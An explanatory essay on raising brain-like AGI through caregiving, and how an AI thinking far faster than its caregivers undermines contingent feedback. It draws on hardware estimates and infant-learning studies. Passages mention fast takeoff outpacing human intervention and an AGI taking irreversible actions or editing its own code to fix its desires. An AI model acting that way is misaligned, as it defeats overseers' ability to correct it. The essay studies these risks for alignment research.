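# When an AI learner thinks faster than the people raising it

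## What is the speed mismatch, and why does it matter for raising an AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could learn and do most of what a person can, including work its designers never planned for. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind that would learn, and come to want things, through algorithms similar to the brain's. Some researchers think people could give such a machine good values in roughly the way they give them to children. Engineers would build in some of the innate drives that make humans care about one another. People called caregivers would then teach the machine, answer it, correct it and keep it company while its values formed. Developmental alignment is the broader term for trying to give an AI good values through its learning and upbringing.

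The speed mismatch complicates that plan. Computer chips switch far faster than nerve cells fire, so a brain-like AGI might think hundreds or thousands of times faster than the people raising it. A reply that takes a parent one second is immediate to a child, but to the machine that second could be like a quarter of an hour, and the night its caregivers spend asleep could be like most of a year. Nobody has raised such a learner, so the evidence has to come from child development, neuroscience, learning theory, and the training of present AI systems.

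### The proposal to raise an AI

In 1950, Alan Turing compared training what he called "child machines" to raising a child. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang based a safety argument on this comparison in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015). They argued that a general AI has to cope with surroundings its designers did not foresee, so its later behaviour depends on its experience as well as its code, and no proof about the code can settle how it will turn out. But it will start out ignorant and fairly harmless, and during that time people can choose what it learns. They concluded that a proper education is the best hope for a safe AGI.

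The idea is still current. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) makes the general case that expectations about AGI and its safety should draw on animals and especially humans, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends a style of parenting in which humans start with firm control and loosen it in careful steps negotiated with the AI.

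Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has written about what an AI would need before anyone started raising it. *Two subsystems*, the third post in his series on brain-like AGI, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the neocortex, builds up concepts and habits over a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem and holds the innate drives, including curiosity and kindness towards friends. Some of these drives are social instincts, such as compassion and the wish to be liked, which underlie human social and moral feeling. Byrnes proposes working out how the circuits behind these instincts operate, editing them where possible (less schadenfreude, more compassion), installing them in an AGI and giving it a suitable life. In his summary, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified, appropriate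 social instincts plus appropriate life experience yield an AGI with prosocial goals and values.

Life experience would not be enough without the instincts. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in human homes from birth, with affection and firm limits, and the stories often end in serious injury. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly argued that a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible would still want that even if loving parents raised it.

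Jilk and colleagues had proposed something close to this in 2017, for what they called neuromorphic AGI. They thought it was appropriate to reason by analogy with people about a machine that imitates the brain's essential computations, though not about other kinds of AI. They suggested that drives towards social interaction might be essential to the machine's mental development and might also help make it friendly to humans. Developers would install these drives first and then raise the machine in a loving human family.

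One co-author of the 2017 paper has since become less optimistic about the plan. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* endorses much of the paper's logic but not its optimistic conclusions, and the co-author gives two reasons in the discussion below it. An AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it did, humans are not well aligned outside their own society, and an AGI would not share that setting. Speed makes the second problem worse. A child spends much of every day among people, while a machine that lives through hours or days between two human remarks is among people only occasionally, however kind the remarks are.

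### Two clocks

Wall-clock time is ordinary time, as the caregivers live it. Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking or experience the learner gets through; the phrase makes no claim that the machine is conscious. The speedup factor, k, relates the two:

k = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

Any wait lasts k times as long for the learner as for the people raising it. At k = 365, the learner lives through a year for each day that they do. Nobody knows what k would be for a real system, so the table covers four values.

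| Speedup factor (k) | A one-second reply | An eight-hour night | A week's absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 3.3 days | 10 weeks |
| 100 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 33 days | 1.9 years |
| 365 | about 6 minutes | 122 days | 7 years |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 333 days | 19 years |

If the learner thinks ten times as fast as its caregiver (k = 10), a conversation between them would be awkward but still recognisable as one. At k = 1,000, a caregiver's week-long holiday would be equivalent to about 19 years for the learner, roughly the length of a human childhood.

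These problems can arise even if the machine is no cleverer than a person. That distinguishes them from the better-known "fast takeoff" hypothesis, in which an AI of roughly human level improves its own intelligence within seconds, hours or days, too fast for people to react. Bieger and colleagues reply that nobody expects an AI to go from harmless to threatening in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene, and should let the AI develop only as far as they are comfortable with. A high k weakens that reply even if takeoff never happens, because the AI goes through the ordinary steps of growing up so quickly. At k = 365, a learner with six years of experience on Monday has thirteen by the following Monday. The same speed makes negotiated parenting difficult. If the AI raises an objection in the evening and its caregivers answer after a night's sleep, the delay at k = 1,000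 is equivalent to eleven months for the AI.

### Prompt, delayed and batched replies

When a toddler snatches a toy and a parent says straight away that the other child is crying, the parent is giving a contingent response, one that depends on what the learner has just done and follows it closely in time. If the parent waits until bedtime, the feedback is delayed. It still depends on the snatching, but a lot has happened in between. If the parent keeps a list all week and goes through it on Sunday, the feedback is batched, because judgments about a stretch of behaviour are delivered together. Delay and batching both make it harder to work out which earlier action a reward, correction or outcome belongs to, a task called credit assignment. When the learner speeds up, contingent responses become delayed ones even if the caregiver does nothing differently.

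Some kinds of teaching depend more than others on the tutor keeping up with the learner. *Raising AI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, 2014) lists nine ways to tutor an artificial learner. Two of them, coaching and teleoperation, need the tutor to be present. In coaching, the tutor tells the learner what to do as the situation arises. In teleoperation, the tutor takes over the learner's actions for a while, as a tennis instructor moves a student's arm. But a tutor can explain a task before practice begins or prepare a sequence of easier tasks in advance, and a learner can imitate a demonstration without the tutor's active involvement.

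The paper illustrates most of these methods on small problems, such as finding a way across a 15-by-15 grid. The tutored programs it reports on reached optimal behaviour in fewer steps than an untutored one, but their tutors were pieces of code. For coaching, the researchers added an input that indicated which move the program should make. Code can provide that kind of help at the program's speed over many thousands of steps, which a person could not do. The results are some evidence that tutoring helps a machine learn a task, but they don't show whether a human could tutor a fast one or whether any of this carries over from tasks to values.

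### Why developers might skip the human family

Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in a loving human family would probably work for the life-experience half of his formula, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or optimal. He offers these views while saying that it is premature to speculate before anyone understands the instincts. His practical objection is about competition between developers.

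Byrnes estimates that because chips are so much faster than neurons, even a very inefficient imitation of the brain might run at a thousand times human speed, though he allows that the true figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed, a computer gets through twenty years of life experience in about a week. But if training also requires thousands of hours of live interaction with a human, that part can't be sped up. Five thousand hours, for example, would take about thirty weeks even if people worked in shifts day and night. Developers may need many attempts before one AGI turns out well, and every attempt would carry the same delay. In those thirty weeks, a rival team that believes, rightly or wrongly, that human interaction is unnecessary could make about thirty attempts. Byrnes concludes that if there is any way to minimise live interaction and still end up with prosocial motivations,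 people should be striving to find it.

He mentions two possibilities. Ten copies of the learner could talk with ten different people for an hour, and developers could then merge what the copies had learned. Or the learner might pick up most of what it needs by watching people on video, which it can play at any speed.

The strength of the argument depends on numbers that nobody knows. At k = 10, twenty years of experience already take two years to compute, so thirty weeks of conversation would lengthen the job by less than a third. "Thousands of hours" is also a guess, since no one knows how much live company an AI needs to learn the right values. But there will be competitive pressure as long as some developers believe they can do without the caregivers. Those developers will be quicker whether or not they are right, and if they are wrong, the fault may not show until the machine is in use.

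The argument also assumes that the machine waits for people. If it pauses or slows down during each conversation, the human pace determines how long training takes, which causes the delay. If it keeps running at full speed, training stays short, but the learner experiences every wait in the table.

Forum users had discussed this problem years earlier, in the comments on Kaj Sotala's post *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (19 April 2015). Sotala described a "childhood" in which an AI's power and intelligence would rise gradually while programmers told it what was good or bad. He conceded that this would get tricky if its abilities rose suddenly. Another commenter agreed, and added that a machine at roughly the level of a human child could presumably start teaching itself, for instance by reading the internet, and that it would likely come to do this much faster.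 The commenter said people would then need "ways to speed up human interaction and supervision to match."

Byrnes gives a reason to worry less about an AGI's childhood, though he treats it only as a starting point. A brain-like AGI would keep learning all its life. Grown children who move to a distant city often find that behaviour and beliefs quite unlike their parents' suit them better, and an AGI out in the world would likewise settle into whatever suits its drives and circumstances. On this reasoning alone, badly timed guidance in the early years would do little lasting harm. But people from very different cultures do keep different ideas of a good life. An AGI might also take irreversible actions before later experience had corrected it, or alter its own code in a way that made its childhood desires permanent.

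### Late, few and mostly alone

The mismatch contains three separate problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others as they were.

A fast learner gets its caregiver's responses late. If the caregiver needs ten seconds to take in what the learner has done and respond, then at k = 1,000 the response arrives 2 hours and 47 minutes after the action in the learner's subjective time. By then the learner may have done many other things.

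The learner also gets few replies for the amount it experiences. The same caregiver, answering without a break, gives one reply for every 2 hours and 47 minutes of the learner's time. Ten caregivers answering in turn could give one every 17 minutes, but each reply would still be about something the learner did almost three hours earlier.

The learner also spends most of its life without people, even if it pauses for every conversation so that no reply is ever late. Twenty subjective years contain about 175,000 hours. The 5,000 hours of human company that extended a week's training to more than half a year would fill less than 3 per cent of them. The learner would spend the rest reading, practising, thinking, or perhaps talking with copies of itself, and it would be learning then too.

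## How much faster than its caregivers would the learner be?

Serious guesses for k run from about 1 to 1,000 or more. They differ mostly over how much a developer can speed up a single train of thought by adding more chips. Byrnes thinks a thousandfold speedup is plausible. Jacob Cannell, who also expects AGI to resemble the brain, argues in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) that the first brain-sized systems will probably run at close to human speed, many copies at a time. Either way, a machine could get through a childhood's worth of experience within a few months, but the caregivers' job would be very different in the two cases.

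### From chip speed to a thousandfold speedup

Byrnes starts with how quickly the parts work. A 2-gigahertz chip switches every half a nanosecond. Most operations in neurons, by what he calls a low-confidence impression, have a timing accuracy of about 5 milliseconds, which is 10 million times longer. But the brain's billions of neurons all work at once, while a chip has to do much of the same work in turn. Byrnes therefore supposes that engineers turn out to be 10,000 times worse than the brain at spreading the work out:

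10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000

The 10,000 is an allowance he chose because it seemed generous. Nobody has measured it.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* also gives a reason to distrust the 10 million figure. A chip needs many ticks of its clock to do anything useful. On Nvidia's A100, an AI chip released in 2020, reaching the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reaching the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine a layer's inputs with its learned connection strengths. Even the smallest of these takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, or about 140,000 ticks.

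Even with those times, the learner could think much faster than its caregivers. If one multiplication could do the work of one 5-millisecond step in the brain, k would be about 50 at the efficient pace and about 1,100 at the quickest. The comparison is crude, because a whole brain's connections would fill a great many chips, and the chips would lose time exchanging results. The quickest pace would also be expensive, because it leaves most of each chip idle.

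In the discussion below that post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a much faster design. He estimated that a network could run about a million times faster than the brain if every connection had its own circuit. For a network the size of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion connection strengths, this would take as much silicon as 310,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The post's author called the idea speculative and objected that signals would take too long to cross hardware of that size. The engineer himself doubted that anyone would build it, since the same silicon would make more money running slower systems that share their circuits.

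### What one mind would cost to run

Whether anyone could afford to run a learner at k = 1,000 depends on the cost of running it at k = 1. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimated the hardware needed for an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, using algorithms that researchers had spent a few years refining. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed or better, and an 85 per cent chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at one-fifth of human speed or better.

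Byrnes counts the signals in a brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second. That makes at most 100 trillion signals a second, and Byrnes allows one arithmetic operation for each. The graphics card can do 83 trillion operations a second, so it would run the mind at about 0.8 times human speed. He took the method from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to ten times as many signals and up to 100 operations for each.

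Byrnes considers his figure very conservative, because an AGI needn't imitate individual neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it takes vastly longer to do so by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He suggests that running the brain's learning algorithms directly might take 100 times less computation, though he admits that he doesn't justify the number. If he is right, the card can do arithmetic fast enough for k = 80.

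Other people's estimates are much higher. The researcher Davidad argued for 1,000 operations per synapse per second. The median estimate from 108 people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was 300,000 trillion operations per second, for a definition of AGI that Byrnes considers much less demanding than his own. The table converts these figures into RTX 4090 cards and also includes an estimate from Cannell, who counts memory traffic instead of arithmetic.

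| Estimate | Cards for one mind at k = 1 | Cards for one mind at k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes, upper bound | about 1 | about 1,200 |
| Cannell, memory traffic | 100 | 100,000 |
| Davidad | about 1,200 | 1.2 million |
| Metaculus median | about 3,600 | 3.6 million |

The last column assumes that a thousand times as many cards would make one mind a thousand times as fast. That is optimistic, since cards working on the same thought have to wait for one another. Even so, the card counts range from 1,200 gaming cards, which a startup could buy, to 3.6 million, which would take a very large company or a state.

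Byrnes lists several ways he could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle the brain uses to save computation and use brute force instead. He also worries about unknown unknowns, and that his treatment of memory may be deeply confused. He still kept to the estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), where he guesses that one gaming graphics card could both train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it. He expects the world to already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such AGIs at human speed.

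That last expectation is about the number of minds and doesn't require any of them to be fast. A developer with 1,000 suitable cards could run 1,000 minds at k = 1 even if running one mind at k = 1,000 were impossible.

### The memory bottleneck

Cannell thinks the second of those options is much harder than the first. Most neural networks run on graphics processors, or GPUs, whose memory is separate from the circuits that calculate. By his 2022 figures, a GPU can do up to a thousand trillion simple operations a second but fetch only about a trillion bytes from memory in that time. Its calculating circuits sit idle unless it uses each number it fetches about a thousand times.

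A single mind doesn't allow that much reuse, because each step of its thinking uses a given connection strength once, and the next step can't begin until this one has finished. In the discussion below Byrnes's hardware post, Cannell estimated that a network of 100 trillion synapses would have to move about 100 trillion bytes a second to run at human speed. An RTX 4090 moves one trillion, so running the network at that speed takes 100 cards. But once a connection strength has arrived, the chip can apply it to other copies of the mind in little extra time. Cannell concludes that 1,000 GPUs could run 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, as long as the agents share most of their skills and memories. He thinks a large speedup for any one of them is unlikely.

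A simple ratio captures most of his disagreement with Byrnes. Let B be the bytes the hardware can fetch per second, and m the bytes a mind must fetch for each second of its own thought. Memory then limits the mind's speed to

k = B ÷ m

For one RTX 4090, B is a trillion. Cannell's m is 100 trillion, so k is 0.01. Byrnes originally argued that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information. The card could read all of that 100 times a second, and he thinks this is very likely enough for thought at human speed, so k would be at least 1. k might be higher still, because people often need a hint to remember something, which suggests that a thought draws on only a small part of memory. If that part were 1 per cent, k could reach 100 before memory became the limit.

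In June 2024 Byrnes raised his ceiling to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a savant who supposedly memorised 9,000 books or more almost word for word. Cannell objects that compressing information saves space but makes a computer do more work each time it uses that information, and he argues that the brain uses extra synapses to avoid that work. Byrnes replies that GPT-3, which is far more compact, seems to get about ten times as much thinking out of each operation as the brain does. Cannell redoes the calculation and finds the two roughly equal. These estimates are too loose to settle the matter, and nobody has a working brain-like algorithm whose memory traffic they could measure.

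The answer matters a lot for k, because some chips avoid the bottleneck by keeping memory and calculation together. Cannell mentions one from Cerebras that is the size of a whole silicon wafer and holds 40 gigabytes. He expects a brain-sized network to need about 10 terabytes, or 250 times as much, and says the chip can run only networks the size of an insect's or a lizard's brain, though at enormous speed. But three such chips would hold everything that Byrnes thinks an adult brain has learned, so if Byrnes is right about memory, the hardware to run a single mind very fast may already be on sale.

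Cannell also has an economic reason to expect a small k at first. The computing power a mind needs is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by its speed, so the same mind costs ten times as much to run at k = 10 as at k = 1. If AGI needs a network as large as a brain, the first team to build AGI will probably have only about enough hardware to run it at human speed.

Byrnes doubts that the first AGI will need the full capacity of the biggest computers available. People run far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones, so a startup or a university group might find the right algorithm on machines it already owns. A richer company could then run that algorithm on a thousand times as many chips. In that case k might start near 1 and jump as soon as somebody paid for the extra chips, possibly before anyone had finished raising the first AGI.

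### What present models show about speed

Language models show how much serial and parallel speed can differ, though they are not brain-like AGI. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a large model needs about 200 sequential matrix multiplications per token. At 100 microseconds each on an A100 chip, that comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Later chips are faster, as are smaller networks on the same chip, but in an ordinary language model each token still depends on the ones before it.

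The post describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed. Cannell counts human experience at about 300 tokens a minute, roughly the pace of steady reading, which would make the model ten times as fast. In the discussion below the post, a comparison with a quick typist gives a factor of about 20. The same hardware can also work on replies in many other conversations during the 20 milliseconds each token takes.

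The figures for training are far larger. Cannell assumed GPT-3 was trained on 500 billion tokens. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute, day and night, would need about 3,200 years to read them all, which Cannell rounds up to 5,000. The training took a few months, so he estimates that it ran about 10,000 times as fast as a human life.

That does not mean k = 10,000, because in training the computer doesn't go through the text from beginning to end. It takes in many passages at once, processes a thousand or so successive tokens of each together, and then adjusts the network once for all of them. If each adjustment covered a million tokens, GPT-3 would have had 500,000 adjustments, or about one every 20 seconds over four months. A child can learn something from one remark and use it in the next. By this estimate, GPT-3 read thousands of years' worth of text but had fewer successive chances to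 learn than a child has in a few years of conversation.

Writing speed doesn't measure k either. GPT-3 did not learn while it wrote, so a day of output added nothing to its upbringing. Tokens are also a poor measure of thought, since a model may write hundreds of them to work out an answer that a person sees at once. The speed advantage also varies with the task. One commenter on the clock-speed post estimated that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying large whole numbers, but about 20 times faster at producing text. In 1997, chess programs on home computers could match the top human players only with far more time to think. A brain-like AGI could be just as uneven, with different values of k for arithmetic and for working out why its caregiver is upset.

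### One fast mind or a hundred copies

Cannell expects an AGI to need about 20 years of experience. He thinks developers can fit that into about 73 days, a hundredfold speedup, by running copies that share what they learn. As a precedent he cites VPT, a program that by his account reached expert human level at the video game Minecraft after training on the equivalent of ten years of human play. He proposes raising the copies in simulated societies, but developers could use the same method with human caregivers.

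If a developer runs n copies of a learner, each with a speedup factor of k, they gain n × k days of experience per day. One mind at k = 100 and 100 copies at k = 1 both gain 100 days of experience per day, but the two cases are very different for their caregivers. Suppose a single caregiver works an eight-hour shift and takes ten seconds to give each answer.

| In one wall-clock day | One mind at k = 100 | 100 copies at k = 1 |
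| --- | --- | --- |
| Experience gained | 100 days in one life | 1 day in each of 100 lives |
| Subjective wait for a reply | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 10 seconds, if the caregiver is free |
| Subjective length of the 16 hours off shift | 67 days | 16 hours |
| Caregiver's time | 8 hours for the one mind | under 5 minutes for each copy |

The fast mind has the caregiver to itself for the whole shift, but by its own sense of time it waits more than a quarter of an hour for every answer. Extra caregivers could cover the nights, but they wouldn't make replies arrive any sooner. The copies can talk at an ordinary pace, but 99 of them are alone at any given moment.

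A developer with enough money could solve the second problem by hiring 300 caregivers to work in eight-hour shifts, so that each of the 100 copies always had company. Between them, the caregivers would still have to work all 175,000 hours of those 20 years within the 73 days. A more modest plan of 5,000 hours of live conversation would be much quicker. It would take one learner about thirty weeks, but 100 copies would need only 50 hours each, so a hundred caregivers at a time could finish in just over two days. If Cannell is right about hardware, developers would face much less competitive pressure to skip the human family.

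This works only if developers can combine what the copies learn. If they do so once a day, at midnight, and a caregiver corrects one copy at nine in the morning for lying, the other 99 can go on telling the same lie for 15 hours. Some of the lesson may never transfer. In the parallel training that Cannell describes, copies share long-term memory but each has its own short-term memory, so the others might learn the rule without remembering the conversation that taught it.

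Copies running in parallel also miss the sequence of events in a single life. A child who breaks a promise on Monday may find on Tuesday that a friend no longer trusts her, and may spend the rest of the week winning the friend back. A hundred copies living through the same Monday don't experience what follows from it. Byrnes thinks ten simultaneous hours of conversation might teach almost as much as ten successive ones, especially if the topics differ. This is believable for skills, since current training methods routinely pool lessons from many streams of data. There is no comparable evidence for friendship or trust.

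Developers could also combine the two kinds of speed. A hundred copies at k = 10 would together gain 1,000 days of experience per day. Each copy would wait 100 subjective seconds for a ten-second reply, which is probably long enough for a toddler to lose interest.

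## How quickly must a caregiver respond for a child to learn?

In several early experiments, infants learned nothing from a reward that came three seconds after they had earned it. Later researchers taught a few infants across delays of three and five seconds, so the limit isn't sharp. If an AI needed replies just as promptly in subjective time, its caregivers would start to be too slow once it thought only about ten times as fast as they do.

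### Rewards that come a few seconds late

The experiments rely on operant conditioning, in which a learner repeats an action more often because something pleasant follows it. Ramey and Ourth (1971), in *Delayed reinforcement and vocalization rates of infants*, tried to make babies vocalise more by rewarding their sounds, but failed when the reward was late. Millar (1972) studied the question in a monograph, *A study of operant conditioning under delayed reinforcement in early infancy*. Keren‐Portnoy, Daffern and colleagues (2021), in *Did I just do that?*, summarise Millar's findings for infants of six to eight months. A delay of one or two seconds weakened their learning, and a delay of three seconds prevented it.

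By 1992, three studies had failed to condition infants with a three-second delay. Reeve, Reeve and colleagues (1992) tried again with three infants aged four to six months. An adult waited three seconds after an infant made a sound before giving a friendly response. The researchers alternated this arrangement with a comparison condition, and the infants vocalised more in the delayed-response condition. Reeve, Reeve and Poulson (1993) then found the same result in six infants aged two to six months, with delays of three and five seconds. The infants had no cue during the wait that a response was coming.

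The findings may conflict because delay slows learning without preventing it. If a baby coos, then kicks and looks at the ceiling before a smile arrives three seconds later, the smile may strengthen the looking. Over many trials, the coo will precede the smile more reliably than anything else does, so the baby can work out the connection, but a short experiment may end before that happens. The samples of three and six infants are too small to establish how long a typical baby can wait, but they show that three seconds is not a fixed limit.

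If this explanation is right, a fast learner would need more replies to learn each lesson because the replies come late, but it already gets few.

Infants notice even shorter lags. In one experiment, 34 three-month-olds watched their mothers over a television link, live for two minutes and with the picture and sound one second late for another two. They looked at their mothers for longer when the link was live. In the reverse test, the mothers behaved no differently when their baby's image was a second late. This suggests that the adult in a conversation can miss a lag that matters to the infant. The experiment measured looking rather than learning, though, so it doesn't show that a one-second lag harms a baby.

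### The same replies at the wrong moments

Goldstein, King and West (2003), in *Social interaction shapes babbling*, changed the timing of mothers' replies but kept the amount the same. They worked with eight-month-olds, who are at about the age when babies begin to form syllables. The news outlet KSL reported that the study had two groups of 15 mothers.

*How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?* (Sturdy and Nicoladis, 2017) describes the procedure. Each mother and baby had 30 minutes to get used to the setting, and the researchers then recorded ten minutes of normal behaviour. For the next ten minutes, every mother had to smile and move towards her baby without speaking. Mothers in the contingent group did this when their baby vocalised, while the other mothers did it at times taken from a different mother and baby, whatever their own baby was doing. In the last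 ten minutes, the mothers stopped giving these instructed responses.

Psychologists call the second group a yoked control, because each mother's schedule is tied to somebody else's. Babies in both groups get the same amount of smiling, so any difference in their babbling is probably due to the timing. The babies whose mothers responded contingently vocalised more, and their sounds were closer to speech.

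*Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008) extended the method to speech, with babies of nine and a half months. Some mothers answered babbling with a clear vowel, others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. In the noncontingent condition, as *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* explains, babies heard recordings of the mother's responses that were out of step with their babbling. Babies who got contingent replies began to use the pattern they were hearing, whether vowels or syllables. Those in the noncontingent condition did not, although they also heard their mother's speech.

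The yoked experiment is about as close as human research comes to testing the speed mismatch. A yoked mother is warm and attentive, but her baby still learns less from her because her smiles follow the wrong behaviour. If the learner thinks 1,000 times faster than its caregiver (k = 1,000), a one-second delay between babble and smile lasts nearly 17 subjective minutes. To the learner, that smile could easily look as random as a yoked mother's.

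The comparison is somewhat unfair to the caregiver, though, because her smile still depends on the babble, even if it comes late. If the lag were always 17 minutes, a patient enough learner could discover the connection, whereas a baby with a yoked mother has no connection to discover. But human response times vary. A caregiver might answer after one second on one occasion and after four on the next, and at k = 1,000 those lags would differ by 50 minutes for the learner. The fast learner's situation would therefore lie somewhere between that of Reeve's infants, who learned from late rewards, and that of the yoked babies.

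### How well the findings have held up

Many laboratories, using very different rewards, have found that infants quickly learn which events depend on their own behaviour. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an early experiment by John Watson, who hung a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds. Infants whose toy reacted to their head movements began to move their heads more, while infants in a yoked group, whose toy moved regardless of what they did, did not.

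More recent experiments support this. Keren-Portnoy and colleagues let six-month-olds control coloured shapes on an iPad with their voices, and the infants vocalised more within a single five-minute session. No person was responding, so the effect doesn't depend on affection. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* reports that infants began to respond to the connection between their actions and the effect within tens of seconds, a clearer result than an earlier laboratory experiment obtained with a similar number of infants. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, infants aged five to six months vocalised more and more while a display imitated them, but showed no such increase without the imitation.

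Yoked controls have not always given such a clear result. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, reprints the abstract of an experiment with three infants aged 7 to 12 months. Their caregivers imitated every sound they made for three minutes. In the yoked period that followed, the caregivers listened to a recording of those three minutes and made the same sounds again, regardless of what the infant was doing. Two of the three infants vocalised more during the yoked period, but all three imitated their caregivers more when the replies were contingent on their own sounds.

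It is also uncertain how much contingent replies matter in ordinary homes. *The functional architecture of mother-infant communication* followed mothers and babies through the first nine weeks. The mothers gave no contingent response to most of their babies' smiles and vocalisations, even though the researchers had asked them to engage with the babies. The study also found no evidence that more frequent responses made babies more expressive. Sturdy and Nicoladis point out that in some cultures, parents do not address their children directly until the children begin to speak, and all typically developing children still learn to talk, so frequent, well-timed talk from a parent can't be strictly necessary for language. But those children still live among people who talk to one another and who feed them or pick them up when they cry. A learner at k = 1,000 would hardly ever experience such things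 at its own pace.

The evidence of lasting benefits is better for older infants. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* describes a programme in which McGillion and colleagues trained caregivers of 12-month-olds to notice what interested the child and talk about it. In families of lower socioeconomic status, vocabulary grew faster among children whose caregivers had the training. *Contingency and Synchrony* (Wass, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) reviews work in which 18-month-olds learned an object's name better if an adult said it while the child was looking at the object. Other researchers later repeated that finding with 14-month-olds.

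Wass and colleagues are sceptical of one popular explanation for these effects, that parent and baby learn best when their brain activity is synchronised. They find no strong evidence that synchrony between brains causes learning, and an early finding that mutual gaze strengthens the link between the two brains failed to replicate. The case for quick replies rests on the behavioural experiments and doesn't depend on this explanation.

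### When the replies stop

A fast learner would also experience its caregiver's silences differently. Medical Xpress (2024) reported an experiment by Goldstein and others in which babies interacted for ten minutes with either a person or a toy car. The partner responded to some babies' vocalisations and responded to the others on a yoked schedule. The partner then stopped responding for two minutes.

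Babies vocalised more after the stop, and the ones who had played with the responsive car vocalised most. They grabbed the car, moved it and, in Goldstein's words, "babbled like crazy at it." Psychologists call this an extinction burst, in which a learner whose action has stopped working tries it harder before giving up. Infants may also find the experience unpleasant. In *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect*, three-month-olds in Tajikistan learned that kicking moved a mobile, and they made far more sounds of distress when kicking no longer worked. However, the experiment with the imitating display produced only a hint of a burst, too weak to confirm statistically.

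At k = 1,000, the two minutes in which the car did nothing would last about an eighth of a second for the caregiver. A caregiver who paused for one breath would therefore put the learner through several such silences in a row. If it learned as these infants do, it might first try harder to get a reaction and then stop engaging with people. A learner that understood why its caregivers were slow might be more forgiving, as an adult is with a friend who replies by post. Goldstein doubts that the car would have the same effect on two-year-olds.

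### Why the brain learns better from quick replies

When a reward arrives, the brain has to work out which of the many neurons active in the last few seconds helped earn it. This is called the credit assignment problem. *Modulation of Spike-Timing Dependent Plasticity* describes a proposed solution called an eligibility trace. When two connected neurons fire one after the other, the synapse between them gets a temporary chemical tag. The tag does nothing by itself, but if dopamine, a chemical that signals reward, reaches the synapse before the tag fades, the synapse becomes stronger and the brain is more likely to repeat what it just did.

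In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues measured how long the tag lasts in the nucleus accumbens, part of a region called the striatum that is important for learning from reward. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* sets out the method:

1. They released glutamate, which carries signals between neurons, onto a dendritic spine. A spine is a tiny bump on a neuron that receives such signals.
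2. Immediately afterwards, they made the receiving neuron fire three times. They did this pairing ten times in about one second.
3. They used light to activate dopamine fibres for about a third of a second, after a delay that varied between experiments.
4. After 15 rounds, they checked whether the spine had grown, which indicates a stronger synapse.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* gives the resulting window as roughly 0.3 to 2 seconds after the glutamate signal. Dopamine outside that window did not make the spine grow. Urakubo, Yagishita and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity*, call it a window of "only a few seconds." The exact figure depends partly on where the count starts. Yagishita's group counted from the beginning of the one-second pairing, so a two-second delay by their count is one second after the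 pairing ended.

A simple model shows what speed would do to such a trace. Suppose it decays exponentially, with a time constant τ (the time it takes to fall to about 37 per cent), and a caregiver replies after d seconds of wall-clock time. The learner experiences that delay as k × d, so when the reply arrives, the fraction of the trace left is

e^(−kd/τ)

If τ is 2 subjective seconds and a caregiver replies in one second, 61 per cent of the trace is left at k = 1. Less than 1 per cent is left at k = 10, and at k = 100 effectively nothing is left for the reply to strengthen. A real trace isn't exactly exponential, since dopamine that comes too early also fails, but any trace that fades within seconds will give much the same result.

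Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo* that most experiments on this kind of plasticity used slices of brain tissue without natural reward signals, and that the findings of those experiments conflict. Some theories explain learning from reward without relying on a trace in this way. In retrospective theories, for example, an animal that receives a reward looks back over what came before the reward and considers what could have caused it.

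Human brains evidently have some way round the two-second window, because people often learn from later feedback, such as a parent's ten-second explanation of why a child should apologise. Karin Foerde and Daphna Shohamy reported in 2011 that when feedback came seconds late, people's learning relied on the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, instead of the striatum. The hippocampus has chemical traces too. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, found that dopamine arriving after the event could turn a weakening of hippocampal synapses into a strengthening.

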